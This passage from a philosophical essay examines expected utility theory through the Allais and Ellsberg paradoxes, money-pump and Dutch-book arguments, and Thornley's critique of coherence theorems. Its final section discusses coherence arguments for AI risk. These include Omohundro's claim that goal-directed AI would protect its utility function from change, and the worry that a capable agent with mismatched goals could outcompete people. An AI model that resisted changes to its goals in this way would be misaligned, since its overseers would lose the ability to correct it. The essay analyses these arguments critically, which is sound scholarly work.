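|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

She takes A, as Allais would expect. But C and D produce the same regrets as A and B, so she also takes C. On ticket 1, someone with D has missed 100 million just as someone with B has, so the contrast between "nothing, with regret" and "nothing" disappears. The rule compares the options ticket by ticket, so it obeys the sure-thing principle and can't produce Allais's pattern. More elaborate theories of regret have the same limitation if they compare options in this way. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's theory allows the pattern only if each option has its own draw.

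A disappointed person compares her result with what her own option might have paid on other tickets, whereas a regretful person compares it with what another option would have paid on the same ticket. Suppose the utilities are 0, 9 and 10. Whenever a result falls short of the option's expected utility, we subtract a fifth of the shortfall from the result's utility, and then average over the tickets.

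| Option | Expected utility | Average shortfall | Value after disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 9.01 | 0.099 | 8.990 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.881 | 0.814 |
| D | 1 | 0.900 | 0.820 |

Now she chooses A and D. (Baccelli and Mongin use a formula of David Bell's that measures the shortfall in money, and they judge each option by its worst result. They say this gives A and D, but it actually gives A and C, since winning nothing is more disappointing with D, where the average payoff is 50 million, than with C, where it is 11 million. Averaging repairs the example and leaves their conclusion intact.)

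This theory explains the choices by appealing to disappointment, but it violates the sure-thing principle. The prize on tickets 12 to 100 affects what she expects, and so it affects how bad it is to win nothing on ticket 1. Allais had described the same effect when he said that the outcomes of a lottery can be complementary. Appealing to regret instead would preserve the principle, but it doesn't explain the choices.

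A defender could keep the axiom by counting what the person expected as part of the outcome, but it would then apply to hardly any acts. The axiom applies to acts with outcomes in common, and A and B would no longer share an outcome even on tickets 12 to 100, because 100 million after an expectation of 9 is different from 100 million after an expectation of 9.01. Savage's theorem would also be hard to apply, because it requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. One such assignment gives "nothing, with disappointment" on all 100 tickets, which is impossible because nobody can be disappointed by a result she was certain of.

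### Redescribing the urn

Baccelli and Mongin are more positive about Ellsberg's three-ball urn. The redescription starts with the states of the world. In the original table, a state is the colour of the ball you draw. Suppose the balls are also numbered, ball 1 is red, and balls 2 and 3 may each be black or yellow. A full description of a state then specifies what the urn contains and which number you draw. For each possible urn, each bet has a definite chance of winning.

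| Bet | Both black | Only ball 2 black | Only ball 3 black | Both yellow | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.58 |
| II: black | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | 0.49 |
| III: red or yellow | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 1 | 0.80 |
| IV: black or yellow | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 0.82 |

Each value in the last column is the average of the square roots of the bet's chances of winning, with the four urns treated as equally likely. A drop in the chance of winning lowers the square root more than an equal rise increases it, so a bet whose chances vary from urn to urn gets a lower value than one with the same average chance in every urn. The person prefers I to II and IV to III, as most people do. This is an example of the smooth model of ambiguity, one of the repairs that failed on Machina's examples.

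Unlike talk of regret, the redescription leads to a theory that derives the common choices from a stated attitude. The sure-thing principle also still constrains some choices. If the person knew what was in the urn, she would have to obey the principle when betting on the numbers, so she couldn't make Allais's choices. She would also have to obey it when comparing gambles on which urn she has. The model's failure on Machina's examples is in one way reassuring, because it shows that the model rules something out.

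But this redescription changes the states as well as the outcomes, treating a chance of winning as the outcome of having a particular urn, so it no longer defends Savage's theory. The principle holds separately for the numbers and for the urns, but fails for the two together. Averaging the square roots of chances also differs from maximizing expected utility. The most successful redescription that Baccelli and Mongin examine is therefore a modest repair, and they conclude that anyone facing these counterexamples must in the end either reject the choices or revise the axioms.

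### A utility function for any behaviour

In the cases so far, a defender has to find a plausible feeling or motive. Without that requirement, a single construction fits any behavior. The defender can let utility depend on the whole course of events, including the agent's own actions, and assign 1 to every course of events in which the agent does what it would in fact do, and 0 to every other. The agent's actual behavior then has an expected utility of 1, whatever the probabilities, and no alternative can have a higher one. AI Impacts, citing the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, points out in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behavior is consistent with maximizing some utility function.

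Consider a robot that does nothing but twitch. It doesn't try to twitch as much as possible, and it won't defend itself against someone who wants to unplug it. It still maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. (The 1 has to go to the behaviour as a whole. If the robot earned a point for each twitch, it might do better to stop for a moment and guard its power supply.)

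The construction also covers behaviour that looks like a textbook violation of transitivity. A trader starts with an apple and pays a penny to exchange it for a banana. She pays another penny to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to exchange the carrot for an apple. She now has an apple again and three pence less. But perhaps she wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and each exchange was worth more than a penny to her. On that description her preferences are consistent and she lost nothing by trading. If an observer may always add such details, no series of trades can prove that anyone has lost anything.

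The construction is possible because the observer knows only what the agent does. The axioms restrict preferences over a given set of outcomes and the lotteries between them. If the outcomes in Allais's problem are only sums of money, no utility function is consistent with choosing both A and D, as the algebra showed. If the observer can choose how to describe the outcomes, that restriction disappears. Three replies try to limit this freedom.

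**Utility can be limited to states of the world or to resources.** Suppose that the trader's utility depends only on the fruit and money she ends up with, and that she prefers more money to less. She could have kept her apple and her three pence, so her trades were a mistake. The axioms again rule out some behavior, because the timing and order of her trades no longer affect her utility.

The reply must assume that she wants money. If she were indifferent between all states of the world, every course of action would maximize her utility, and so would the robot's twitching. The reply also assumes that she cares about nothing else. Schwarz complains that economists who restrict preferences to bundles of goods often misrepresent what people value, since real people also care about things like what they leave for others. Under this restriction, Sen's guest would be irrational, and so would anyone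 who kept a promise simply because she had made it. A defender could instead let utility depend on the complete state of the world. But that state includes memories and records of what people did, so preferences about the past could return as preferences about those memories and records.

One possible restriction is to require simple utility functions, since a ranking is useful partly because it is short. Listing someone's choice between every pair of 100 options takes 4,950 entries, but if her choices are transitive, you only need to list the 100 options in order. Applying Filipović's recipe to every option turns each one into 99 outcomes, one for each alternative, so the ranking grows to 9,900 entries. This makes any set of choices transitive, but the ranking is then longer than the list of choices it was meant to summarize.

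Simplicity also separates the robot from a chess program. The shortest way to predict the robot is to say that it twitches. A utility function would have to specify the twitches anyway, and using it to make the prediction would add an unnecessary calculation. But you can predict much of what a good chess program does by asking which moves help it win, even if you know nothing about its code. So the claim that an agent maximizes a *simple* utility function can be false, and is informative when true.

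This reply assumes that we can measure simplicity and that the agent's real concerns are simple. One could measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that predicts the behaviour. That length depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters every comparison by at most a fixed amount, which matters little when there is enough behaviour to predict. The second assumption is harder to defend, because many people care about a large and untidy collection of things that a short utility function would misdescribe. The easiest way to predict behaviour also depends on what the predictor knows. Someone who knows nothing about computers may find it easiest to predict her laptop by imagining that it wants things, but this is more because of what she doesn't know than because of how the laptop works.

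One afternoon's trades fit many explanations, but examining what the agent would do in other situations can rule some of them out. If the trader really wants a banana at one o'clock, she should buy one then even when nobody will offer her a carrot later, and she should turn one down at four. A chess program looks for a different way to win if you change the position, whereas the robot twitches wherever you put it.

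Such experiments test particular utility functions rather than the theory as a whole. The construction that assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does already covers every situation, since it starts from a complete list of what the agent would do in each. If the trader does buy a banana at four, the observer can revise the list. The observations count against the theory only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility wherever it appears, which requires a rule for deciding when two outcomes are the same. Dreier's questions about imaginary choices can expose an inconsistency that no actual choice would reveal, but only in agents that can consider impossible situations and report honestly what they would prefer.

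### What a theory that fits everything is good for

A theory that is consistent with every behaviour can still be useful. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, fits any path a planet could take if we can invent whatever forces we need. Astronomers made predictions with it by adding a law of gravity, which specifies the forces independently of the path they are meant to explain. In the 1840s they used the two laws to infer the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Expected utility theory can also make predictions if we can determine the outcomes, and roughly how much the agent values them, from something other than its choices. For predictions about AI, that information would have to come from how people build and train the systems.

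The theory needs even less when it is used as advice, because the person using it can choose the outcomes herself. The walker with the umbrella knows that she dislikes getting wet, and once she has assigned her utilities, she can use the formula to see that she is about to make a mistake. Herb can use it too, if he decides before looking at the shares that he cares only about returns. But he can't add a new outcome each time he dislikes the formula's recommendation.

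Redescription is also legitimate when there is independent evidence for it. If someone turned down B because she fears regret, that fear should also affect her other preferences. After taking A, for example, she should prefer not to find out which ticket came up, since that ticket might have won her 500 million under B. A person who doesn't mind finding out probably didn't choose A to avoid regret.

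The theory therefore fails the content test if defenders may redescribe outcomes whenever they meet a counterexample, for the same reason as the definition of a polyhedron as any solid that satisfies Euler's formula. If they have to fix the outcomes in advance or support a redescription with separate evidence, the theory passes and rules out a great deal. But it then also rules out the choices of anyone who wants A and D for Allais's reason, expects no regret, and cares only about the money and the chances of winning it. Defenders have to argue that this person is irrational, which requires a reason to accept the axioms that doesn't depend on how we describe her choices.

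## Independent arguments for the axioms and the theory's record of use

The usual defence of the axioms is that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Someone who knowingly pays for a thing she could have kept for free has done badly by her own standards, however sensible each of her preferences looked. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* tries to build a trap of this kind, called a money pump, for violations of every axiom. Money pumps and the other arguments for the formula help it pass the convergence test only if they don't all rely on the assumption that Allais and Ellsberg rejected.

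### Paying to keep what you have

Suppose a coffee drinker can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not a difference of one. When two cups taste the same to her, she prefers the one with less sugar, and otherwise she prefers the sweeter one. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

In the traditional money pump, a seller moves her from one lump to three, then to two, and then back to one for a small fee. This works only if she doesn't know the offers in advance. If she does, she realizes that accepting two lumps would lead her to pay to go back to one. She prefers three lumps to that, so she stops at three and pays nothing.

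In Gustafsson's version, the seller asks for the fee first. The coffee drinker has a cup with one lump, and the seller offers to go away for a penny. If she refuses, he will offer her two lumps in exchange for her cup, and if she refuses that, three. She knows every offer in advance, so she can work backwards. At the last offer, she would swap one lump for three. At the middle offer, she is therefore choosing between two lumps and three, and would take two. So at the start, she is choosing between two lumps and paying a penny to keep her own cup. If she prefers one lump to two strongly enough, she pays, and ends up with the coffee she started with and a penny less.

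She might refuse, objecting that paying for a cup she could have kept is worse than simply paying for a cup. Gustafsson answers with a rule much like Broome's. He thinks it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake, so the two outcomes count as the same. Money-pump arguments therefore also need a theory of reasonable concerns, so they don't avoid the problem of redescription.

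Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic money pump covers only cycles of strict preference, though transitivity can be violated in other ways. For example, a drinker who cares only about taste is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Gustafsson uses gambles on a horse race to construct a money pump against her.

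| | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Second gamble | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |
| Third gamble | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |

The first gamble is better than the second if horse 3 wins, and no worse otherwise. The second is better than the third in the same way, and the third is better than the first. If she ranks gambles by this kind of dominance, her preferences form a strict cycle and the seller can start taking her money. If the horses are equally likely to win, every gamble gives a one-third chance of each cup, so she could avoid the cycle by saying that she cares only about her chances of getting each cup and is indifferent among all three gambles. But she would then be rejecting a dominance rule that few people want to give up.

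### A pump for the Allais chooser

The money pump for independence works against an Allais chooser who weights chances by r(p) = p² and gives 0, 100 and 500 million francs utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose she holds a guaranteed 100 million, and someone is about to draw one of Savage's 100 tickets. If the ticket is numbered 1 to 11, she may swap her 100 million for a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million; otherwise she keeps it.

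Before the draw, a plan to refuse the swap is worth 1 to her. A plan to accept it amounts to Allais's lottery B, which is worth 0.9901, so she prefers to refuse. But if the offer comes, she will accept, because the gamble is then worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 and the money in hand is worth 1. She can foresee this, so she will pay before the draw to have the offer cancelled. If every franc up to 100 million adds the same utility, she will pay almost 990,000 francs. Whichever ticket is drawn, she ends up with less than the 100 million she could have had by refusing the swap.

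An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities doesn't have this problem. She values the plan to accept the gamble at 1.09 before the draw, and the gamble itself at 1.82 when the offer comes. Both values are more than 1, so she plans to accept the gamble and then accepts it.

Gustafsson gives another money-pump argument against people who choose both A and D. Suppose a fair coin will give such a person lottery C on heads and lottery B on tails. After the toss, she would pay 500,000 francs to swap C for D, or to swap B for A. But before the toss, her prospects are the same whether or not she plans to swap: a 5% chance of 500 million, a 50% chance of 100 million and a 45% chance of nothing. She can therefore foresee paying 500,000 francs for no improvement in her prospects, so she will pay a seller 400,000 francs beforehand not to offer the swaps.

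The same money pump works on people with Ellsberg's preferences. It improves on Raiffa's argument about the two plans because the swaps happen after the coin has landed, so it doesn't rely on his inference from preferring each bet to preferring the plan.

Elga and Gustafsson's *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026) extends the attack well beyond the maxmin models that Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticized. Suppose a woman would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on drawing a black ball from an urn whose contents are unknown, and would rather bet on tails than against black. She is about to learn whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches black and tails matches any other colour. If they match, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet on black. If they don't, a bet on heads pays the same as a bet against black, and a bet on tails pays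 the same as a bet on black.

If, on learning they don't match, she would find black at least as good a bet as heads, then she will find it at least as good whatever she learns, even though she prefers heads now. If she would instead find heads the better bet, then she would also find a bet against black better than a bet on tails. She will therefore find the bet against black at least as good as the bet on tails whatever she learns, even though she prefers tails now. In either case she can foresee abandoning a current preference, and a seller can charge her to prevent it.

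This argument assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive, and that once she has learned something, she cares only about the possibilities that remain. Gustafsson's pumps rest on a similar principle, which he calls *decision-tree separability*: what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what you can still reach from there. The principle is harmless for the coffee drinker, who has no reason to care about cups she can no longer get. For the Allais chooser, it is close to the point in dispute. She says that the 89% chance of 100 million affects how much a 1% chance of nothing matters, but separability requires her to ignore that 89% chance once the draw has ruled it out.

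### Keeping to the plan

She could decide before the draw to refuse the swap, and then refuse it. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. She would then get the full 100 million on every ticket.

Gustafsson objects that the agent would be acting against her own preference if she refused the offer. When it arrives, she values the gamble at 1.65 and the money at 1, and these numbers are supposed to reflect everything she cares about. If making the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants the gamble, she escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences it was meant to discredit. If the plan makes her unable to accept, then she had an extra option at the start, a way to bind herself, and the seller can set up a problem where that option is missing or expensive. If she instead values keeping to her plans, Gustafsson asks why she should, once the reasons for the plan no longer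 apply.

The last objection is weaker than the others. She does have a reason to be someone who keeps to her plans, since people who can't rely on themselves to do so pay 990,000 francs for nothing. Gustafsson replies that this is a reason to adopt the plan, and that it no longer applies once the offer arrives. They disagree about whether rationality should be required of the plan as a whole, as defenders of resolute choice think, or of each choice, as Gustafsson thinks. The money pump argument can't settle that disagreement because it depends on Gustafsson's view.

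Mark Machina gave a different reply in 1989, on which the Allais chooser never acts against a preference. He argued that someone who cares how a gamble's possible outcomes fit together can still care after some of them have been ruled out. When the offer arrives, the Allais chooser still counts the 89% chance that has now passed. She compares 1 with 0.9901, as she did before the draw, and refuses the offer. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. If Abigail wins the toss, Benjamin may ask for another toss because his mother prefers tossing to giving. She can reasonably answer that he has had his chance.

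The mother can say that a fair toss changes the outcome itself, because it makes it fairer for Abigail to have the treat. The Allais chooser can't give a similar explanation, because the 89% chance doesn't change the money. Machina's rule also needs a limit on how far back to count past risks, such as a dangerous operation the chooser survived last year. Where she sets that limit can affect what she chooses, just as including more of her future could in Thoma and Weisberg's argument.

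The money pumps show that a person can't at once have Allais's preferences, ignore what can no longer happen, and always carry out her plans, which is close to Siniscalchi's trade-off for ambiguity. Giving up any of the three has a drawback that an expected utility maximizer doesn't face. This is a real argument for the independence axiom, but it is less separate from Savage's table of tickets than it looks, since both rely on setting aside what can no longer make a difference.

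### The egg and the album

Completeness needs a different kind of money pump, because someone who violates it has no preference that a seller could exploit. Suppose a woman can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, even if a few dollars are added to or taken from either. She has a preferential gap between them. If she starts with the egg, she may swap it for the album, and then swap the album and a dollar for the egg. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but if she makes both, she has lost a dollar for nothing.

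This pump permits the loss but doesn't force it, because she could also stop at B. Gustafsson strengthens it with a rule of caution, which forbids going on to a later choice that might leave you with something worse than what you can take now and can't leave you with anything you prefer to it. He defends the rule by arguing that making both swaps would be irrational, but that the second swap on its own isn't, because by then A is no longer available. So the first swap, he concludes, must be irrational. He adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what you will do later, so the first swap is irrational even if you would refuse the second.

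With this rule he can force her to pay. She holds the egg, and a seller makes up to four offers in this order. The sequence ends if she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | keeps the egg, pays $1 |
| 2 | keeps the egg, pays $2 |
| 3 | gets the album for the egg |
| 4 | gets the album for the egg, pays $1 |

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing might leave her with the album minus $1 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so under the rule she accepts. At the second, her choice is therefore between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might take either. At the first, refusing could leave her with the egg minus $2 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. So she accepts and pays the dollar, though she could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

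In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simple policy she can follow, which is never to choose anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. In the two-swap version, she won't take A-minus after giving up A for B. In the four-offer version, the policy rules out the second offer, which is worse than the first, and the fourth, which is worse than the third. She can safely refuse the first offer and keep the egg.

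Thornley also shows that the policy never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy would make her act against a preference only if it ruled out X for being worse than A, and she thought Y was worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and kept A.

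In the discussion after the essay, Gustafsson objected that this is resolute choice again. When she holds the album, the egg is gone, and having once turned it down gives her no reason to refuse A-minus. He added that a wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, since completing her preferences would protect her equally well. Thornley replied that he was making a prediction about artificial agents. He needs to claim only that they might follow such a policy, whether or not they have a reason to when they choose.

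Even as an account of what rationality requires, the policy is easier to defend than the Allais chooser's plan. To follow her plan, the Allais chooser has to turn down a gamble worth 1.65 and take money worth 1. The woman with the album gives up nothing she prefers, and uses her memory only to choose between options she can't rank. It is hard to see why rationality would forbid that.

Another objection is that the policy gradually completes her preferences. Once she has given up the egg for the album, she acts as if she preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley agrees that she will act as if her preferences were complete once she has turned down a wide enough range of options, but says this may take a very long time or never happen. *Why Not Subagents?* describes another kind of agent with incomplete preferences, which works like a committee choosing a pizza topping. The committee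 changes the topping only if every member prefers the new one. It can never return to an earlier topping, because each change is an improvement for every member, but no single utility function describes its preferences.

### What depends on completeness

Gustafsson's argument for completeness is the weakest of his pumps, and several of the others rely on it.

| Requirement | What Gustafsson offers | Assumes completeness |
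|---|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | money pump | no |
| No Allais or Ellsberg pattern | money pump | no |
| Mixing never reverses a strict preference | money pump | no |
| Transitivity in full | money pump | yes |
| Independence in full | money pump | yes |
| Continuity | almost a money pump | yes |

A person can break the stronger axioms without reversing any preference. She may rank X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, but not rank X against Z. Or she may prefer X to Y, but not rank them once each is mixed with Z. A seller can't exploit these gaps, and Gustafsson excludes them only by assuming that rational people don't have any. So if completeness fails, the money pumps no longer lead to expected utility theory. But people who choose A and D can't defend their choices by rejecting completeness, because the pump against them works whether or not their other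 preferences are complete.

Gustafsson's example for continuity is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death for a second bar. A seller can charge her a fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death, and the same sum to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. The seller gives up almost nothing but does remove a real risk, so the buyer isn't paying for something she could have kept for free.

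Nobody has found a stricter pump, because she can rank options by their chance of death and use expected utility only to break ties. This ranking satisfies the other three axioms, so the plan that looks best to her at the start will still look best at every later choice, and she never has to pay someone to control what she does next.

### Dutch books and the complete class theorem

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability. Suppose a woman names one price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and another price for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. If her prices are 60p and 50p, a bookmaker can sell her both tickets for £1.10 and pay back £1. If they are 40p and 50p, he can buy both for 90p and collect £1. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her prices add up to £1. Similar bets can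 be made against someone who breaks the other laws. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz groups Dutch books with money pumps, because in both a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can lead her to act to her guaranteed disadvantage.

The Dutch book works against the Allais chooser only if she will buy and sell each ticket at a single price. Suppose she values every penny equally. She will pay at most 25p for a ticket that pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, but she won't sell one for less than 75p. A bookmaker who wanted to buy both a heads ticket and a tails ticket from her would have to pay £1.50 for a pair worth £1. Someone with imprecise beliefs can protect herself in the same way. Dutch books therefore support precise probabilities for people who already value small bets at their average payoff, but they don't show how to weigh outcomes once the probabilities are settled.

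The statistician Abraham Wald took another approach in the 1940s with the *complete class theorem*. It concerns policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. When there are finitely many states, observations and acts, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

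For example, suppose a farmer has no forecast and has to choose a crop. The numbers are utilities.

| Crop | Wet season | Dry season |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 |
| Millet | 2 | 8 |
| Beans | 4 | 3 |

If she tosses a coin to choose between rice and millet, she gets 6 on average in a wet season and 4 in a dry one. This is better than beans in both seasons, so no undominated policy includes beans. Any way of drawing lots between rice and millet is undominated, and it maximizes expected utility if the probability of a wet season is one-half, because rice and millet then both have an expected utility of 5, and beans 3.5.

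The theorem starts with a utility function and averages utilities whenever the farmer draws lots. It therefore assumes the treatment of known chances that Allais disputed, and derives only the probabilities for the unknown states. As Thornley points out, it also assumes complete and transitive preferences.

The theorem doesn't require the farmer to have stable beliefs. Suppose she always makes her average return in the worse season as high as possible. She draws lots with a 3/8 chance of planting rice, which gives her 5 on average in either season, and this choice fits a probability of one-half for a wet season. If the value of rice in a wet season then doubles to 20, she lowers the chance of rice to 3/13, and the only probability that fits is 4/13, or about 0.31, though she has learned nothing about the weather. The theorem guarantees only that some probability fits each problem she faces,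 whereas Savage's theorem gives her a single set of probabilities for all of them.

With infinitely many possibilities, even this weaker result can fail. *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which you either pass or name a whole number. You lose if you name the hidden number and win if you name any other. Passing is better than losing and worse than winning. No strategy dominates passing, because any number you name might be the hidden one. But passing never maximizes expected utility, because whatever probabilities you assign, some numbers are so unlikely to be the hidden one that naming one of them has a higher expected utility. One reader replied that a person who passes whatever the odds is still giving up likely gains. Such a person may be too cautious, but a strategy can be too cautious without being dominated.

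### A dispute over a title

Thornley's title, *There are no coherence theorems*, started a separate argument. He defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He examines the theorems people cite for this claim. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book theorems are about beliefs, as is Richard Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from conditions on degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does involve domination, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

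Critics found the title misleading, because the theorems exist and are plainly about what makes an agent coherent. One critic compared Thornley to someone who announces that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem might not hold. Every theorem has assumptions, and a short summary can't list them all. Thornley replied that he doesn't mind how people use the phrase. His point is that no theorem states the claim that the argument about AI relies on.

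Thornley is right on the substance, because nobody in the exchange produced a theorem that derives expected utility from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone. The critics are right that a theorem with an extra assumption is still a theorem, and leaving completeness out of a summary would be a minor fault if the assumption were harmless. But completeness is the assumption that most needs an argument. The money-pump argument for completeness depends on a disputed rule of caution, and an agent can avoid the pump by remembering what it has turned down.

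### The long run

An older argument relies on long-run results rather than on trades or plans. Suppose you can toss a coin, losing $100 on tails and winning $110 on heads. One toss is as likely to lose money as to make it. Over 1,000 tosses, you gain $5,000 on average, and the chance of ending up behind is about 7%. Over 10,000 tosses, that chance falls to about one in a million. Over many independent gambles of similar size, the policy with the highest average payoff almost certainly makes the most money.

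This argument is independent of the others because it follows from the law of large numbers and assumes nothing about separability. It applies even to the Allais chooser. If she values every dollar equally, she turns down a single toss, which is worth −$47.50 to her, but accepts a package of 1,000 tosses, which is worth about $3,100 to her because the wins and losses largely cancel out.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion than the theory needs. Allais's choice comes once in a lifetime, so a loss could not average out over repeated gambles. The argument is also about money, and does not show why someone should maximize her average utility in a single gamble.

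The long run can even be a reason not to maximize the average. Suppose each toss raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Your average wealth grows by 5% a toss, and after 100 tosses it is more than 130 times what you started with. But one head and one tail together multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you get 50 of each, you have about half a percent of your money left. The average is huge only because of a few extremely lucky sequences. To do well in nearly every long series of this kind, you should maximize the average logarithm of your wealth, as Bernoulli recommended, whether or not the logarithm describes how much you want the money. Long-run arguments therefore support different formulas depending on whether gains add or multiply.

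### What the formula has made possible

Expected utility theory does much better on the other half of the convergence test, Carnap's fruitfulness. Statisticians use it to get from evidence to a decision. Suppose a clinic is deciding whether to recall a patient for a second scan, and counts a needless recall as a loss of 1 and a missed tumour as a loss of 9. If the probability of a tumour is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with a recall and 9p without one, so the clinic should recall the patient whenever p is above 0.1. Statisticians can work on estimating p while doctors and patients debate how much worse a missed tumour is than a needless recall. Engineers can set the threshold for a spam filter or a fraud detector by the same calculation.

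In the 1960s, Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt showed how to describe a person's caution with one number, which economists could then use to study insurance, saving and investment. For fairly small risks, the most a person would pay to avoid a gamble is about half its variance multiplied by that number. Someone with $100,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would pay about $500 to avoid a coin toss for $10,000. The theory fits small stakes poorly, because the payment shrinks with the square of the stake. The same person would pay only 5 cents to avoid a toss for $100. Many people pay much more than that to insure a phone, and Rabin's result explains why no sensible utility function can account for it.

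*Reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning that trains programs by rewarding them, usually aims for the highest expected total of future rewards. An equation that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s makes this practical. Let V(s) be the value of a situation s, R(s, a) the immediate reward for taking action a there, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that situation s′ comes next. Then

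V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)

where the sum covers every situation that could follow. A program can start from the end and work backwards, and it has to value each situation only once, however it got there.

Suppose a problem has ten rounds, with two actions in each round and two possible results of each action. Working backwards from the last round takes about 350,000 comparisons between two actions. The Allais chooser can't work this way, because the gamble that is best on its own at a later stage may be wrong for the plan as a whole. Unless she finds a shortcut, she has to compare complete plans, and there are 2¹⁰²³ of them, a number with 308 digits.

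Separability, the assumption that Allais and Ellsberg reject, is also a large part of what makes the theory useful, because it lets people break a problem into pieces, solve each piece and combine the answers. That is an excellent reason to use the formula wherever the pieces are separate, but it is not evidence that they always are, or that a person who cares about how they fit together is irrational.

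People who have to guard against rare disasters often supplement or replace the average. International banking rules, for example, base the capital that banks hold against trading losses on the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. This measure is rank-dependent because it gives full weight to the worst outcomes and none to the rest.

The theory's clearest successes are in cases like an insurer with a million policies. The insurer has enough data to estimate the probabilities, a list of the possible outcomes, and risks that are each small compared with the total. In those conditions, the Allais chooser would accept and reject nearly the same gambles as an expected utility maximizer, as she does with the 1,000 coin tosses. The theory's success there therefore gives little guidance about a single gamble for a fortune, where the two would choose differently.

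## What the diagnosis means for coherence arguments about AI

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with goals would come to maximize expected utility. It would try to be rational, so it would turn its goals into a utility function and then protect that function from change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, later gave a version of the argument that doesn't require the system to rewrite itself. He argued that if people can see an inconsistency and predict the losses it will cause, whatever process made the system so capable should already have removed that inconsistency.

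The philosopher Adam Bales divides the argument into three premises:

- *Exploitability*: an agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
- *Avoidance*: advanced AI will not be open to such losses.
- *Informativeness*: knowing that an AI system acts as if maximizing expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

If exploitability and avoidance are true, advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and so, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, will act as if it maximizes expected utility. This conclusion is useful only if informativeness is also true.

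In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) reconstructs, without endorsing, the further step needed to conclude that AI is dangerous. An agent that maximizes expected utility is supposed to be *goal-directed*, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. A very capable agent like this will probably be better than people at getting what it wants, so any mismatch between its goals and theirs is a serious risk.

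### A prediction about machines

The argument is about what machines will do, and a norm of rationality can't establish that on its own. A chess program would choose the same moves whether or not philosophers agreed that rationality requires complete preferences.

Gustafsson defends the rule of caution in his money pumps by arguing that an agent who breaks it is irrational. Someone who wants to use the same pump to predict an AI system's behaviour needs a reason to think that the system will follow the rule. Grace remarks that coherence arguments won't "fly in from the platonic realm" and reshape anyone. She describes three real causes they could correspond to: an agent might reform its own preferences, its makers or a selection process might favour consistent agents, or consistent agents might outcompete the others.

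Some of the test results therefore matter much more here than others.

| Test | Result for expected utility theory | Premise affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Some informed people stand by Allais's and Ellsberg's choices | None directly |
| Repair | One good alternative for known probabilities, several rivals for unknown ones | None directly, though the repairs describe other ways an AI system might choose |
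| Description | The theory doesn't say which distinctions to include | Avoidance, because finer distinctions make the calculations harder |
| Content | If outcomes aren't fixed, the theory fits any behaviour | Informativeness |
| Convergence | The money pumps need extra assumptions, and continuity has no strict pump | Exploitability |

People's choices in Allais's problem tell us very little about a trained system. Someone who chooses D because 10% and 11% look about the same has a habit that a program with exact arithmetic needn't share. Someone who chooses A and D for Allais's own reasons shows that a mind can value certainty in this way, but not that training will produce one that does. (A system that learns from human writing might pick up human habits, but only tests on such systems could show that.)

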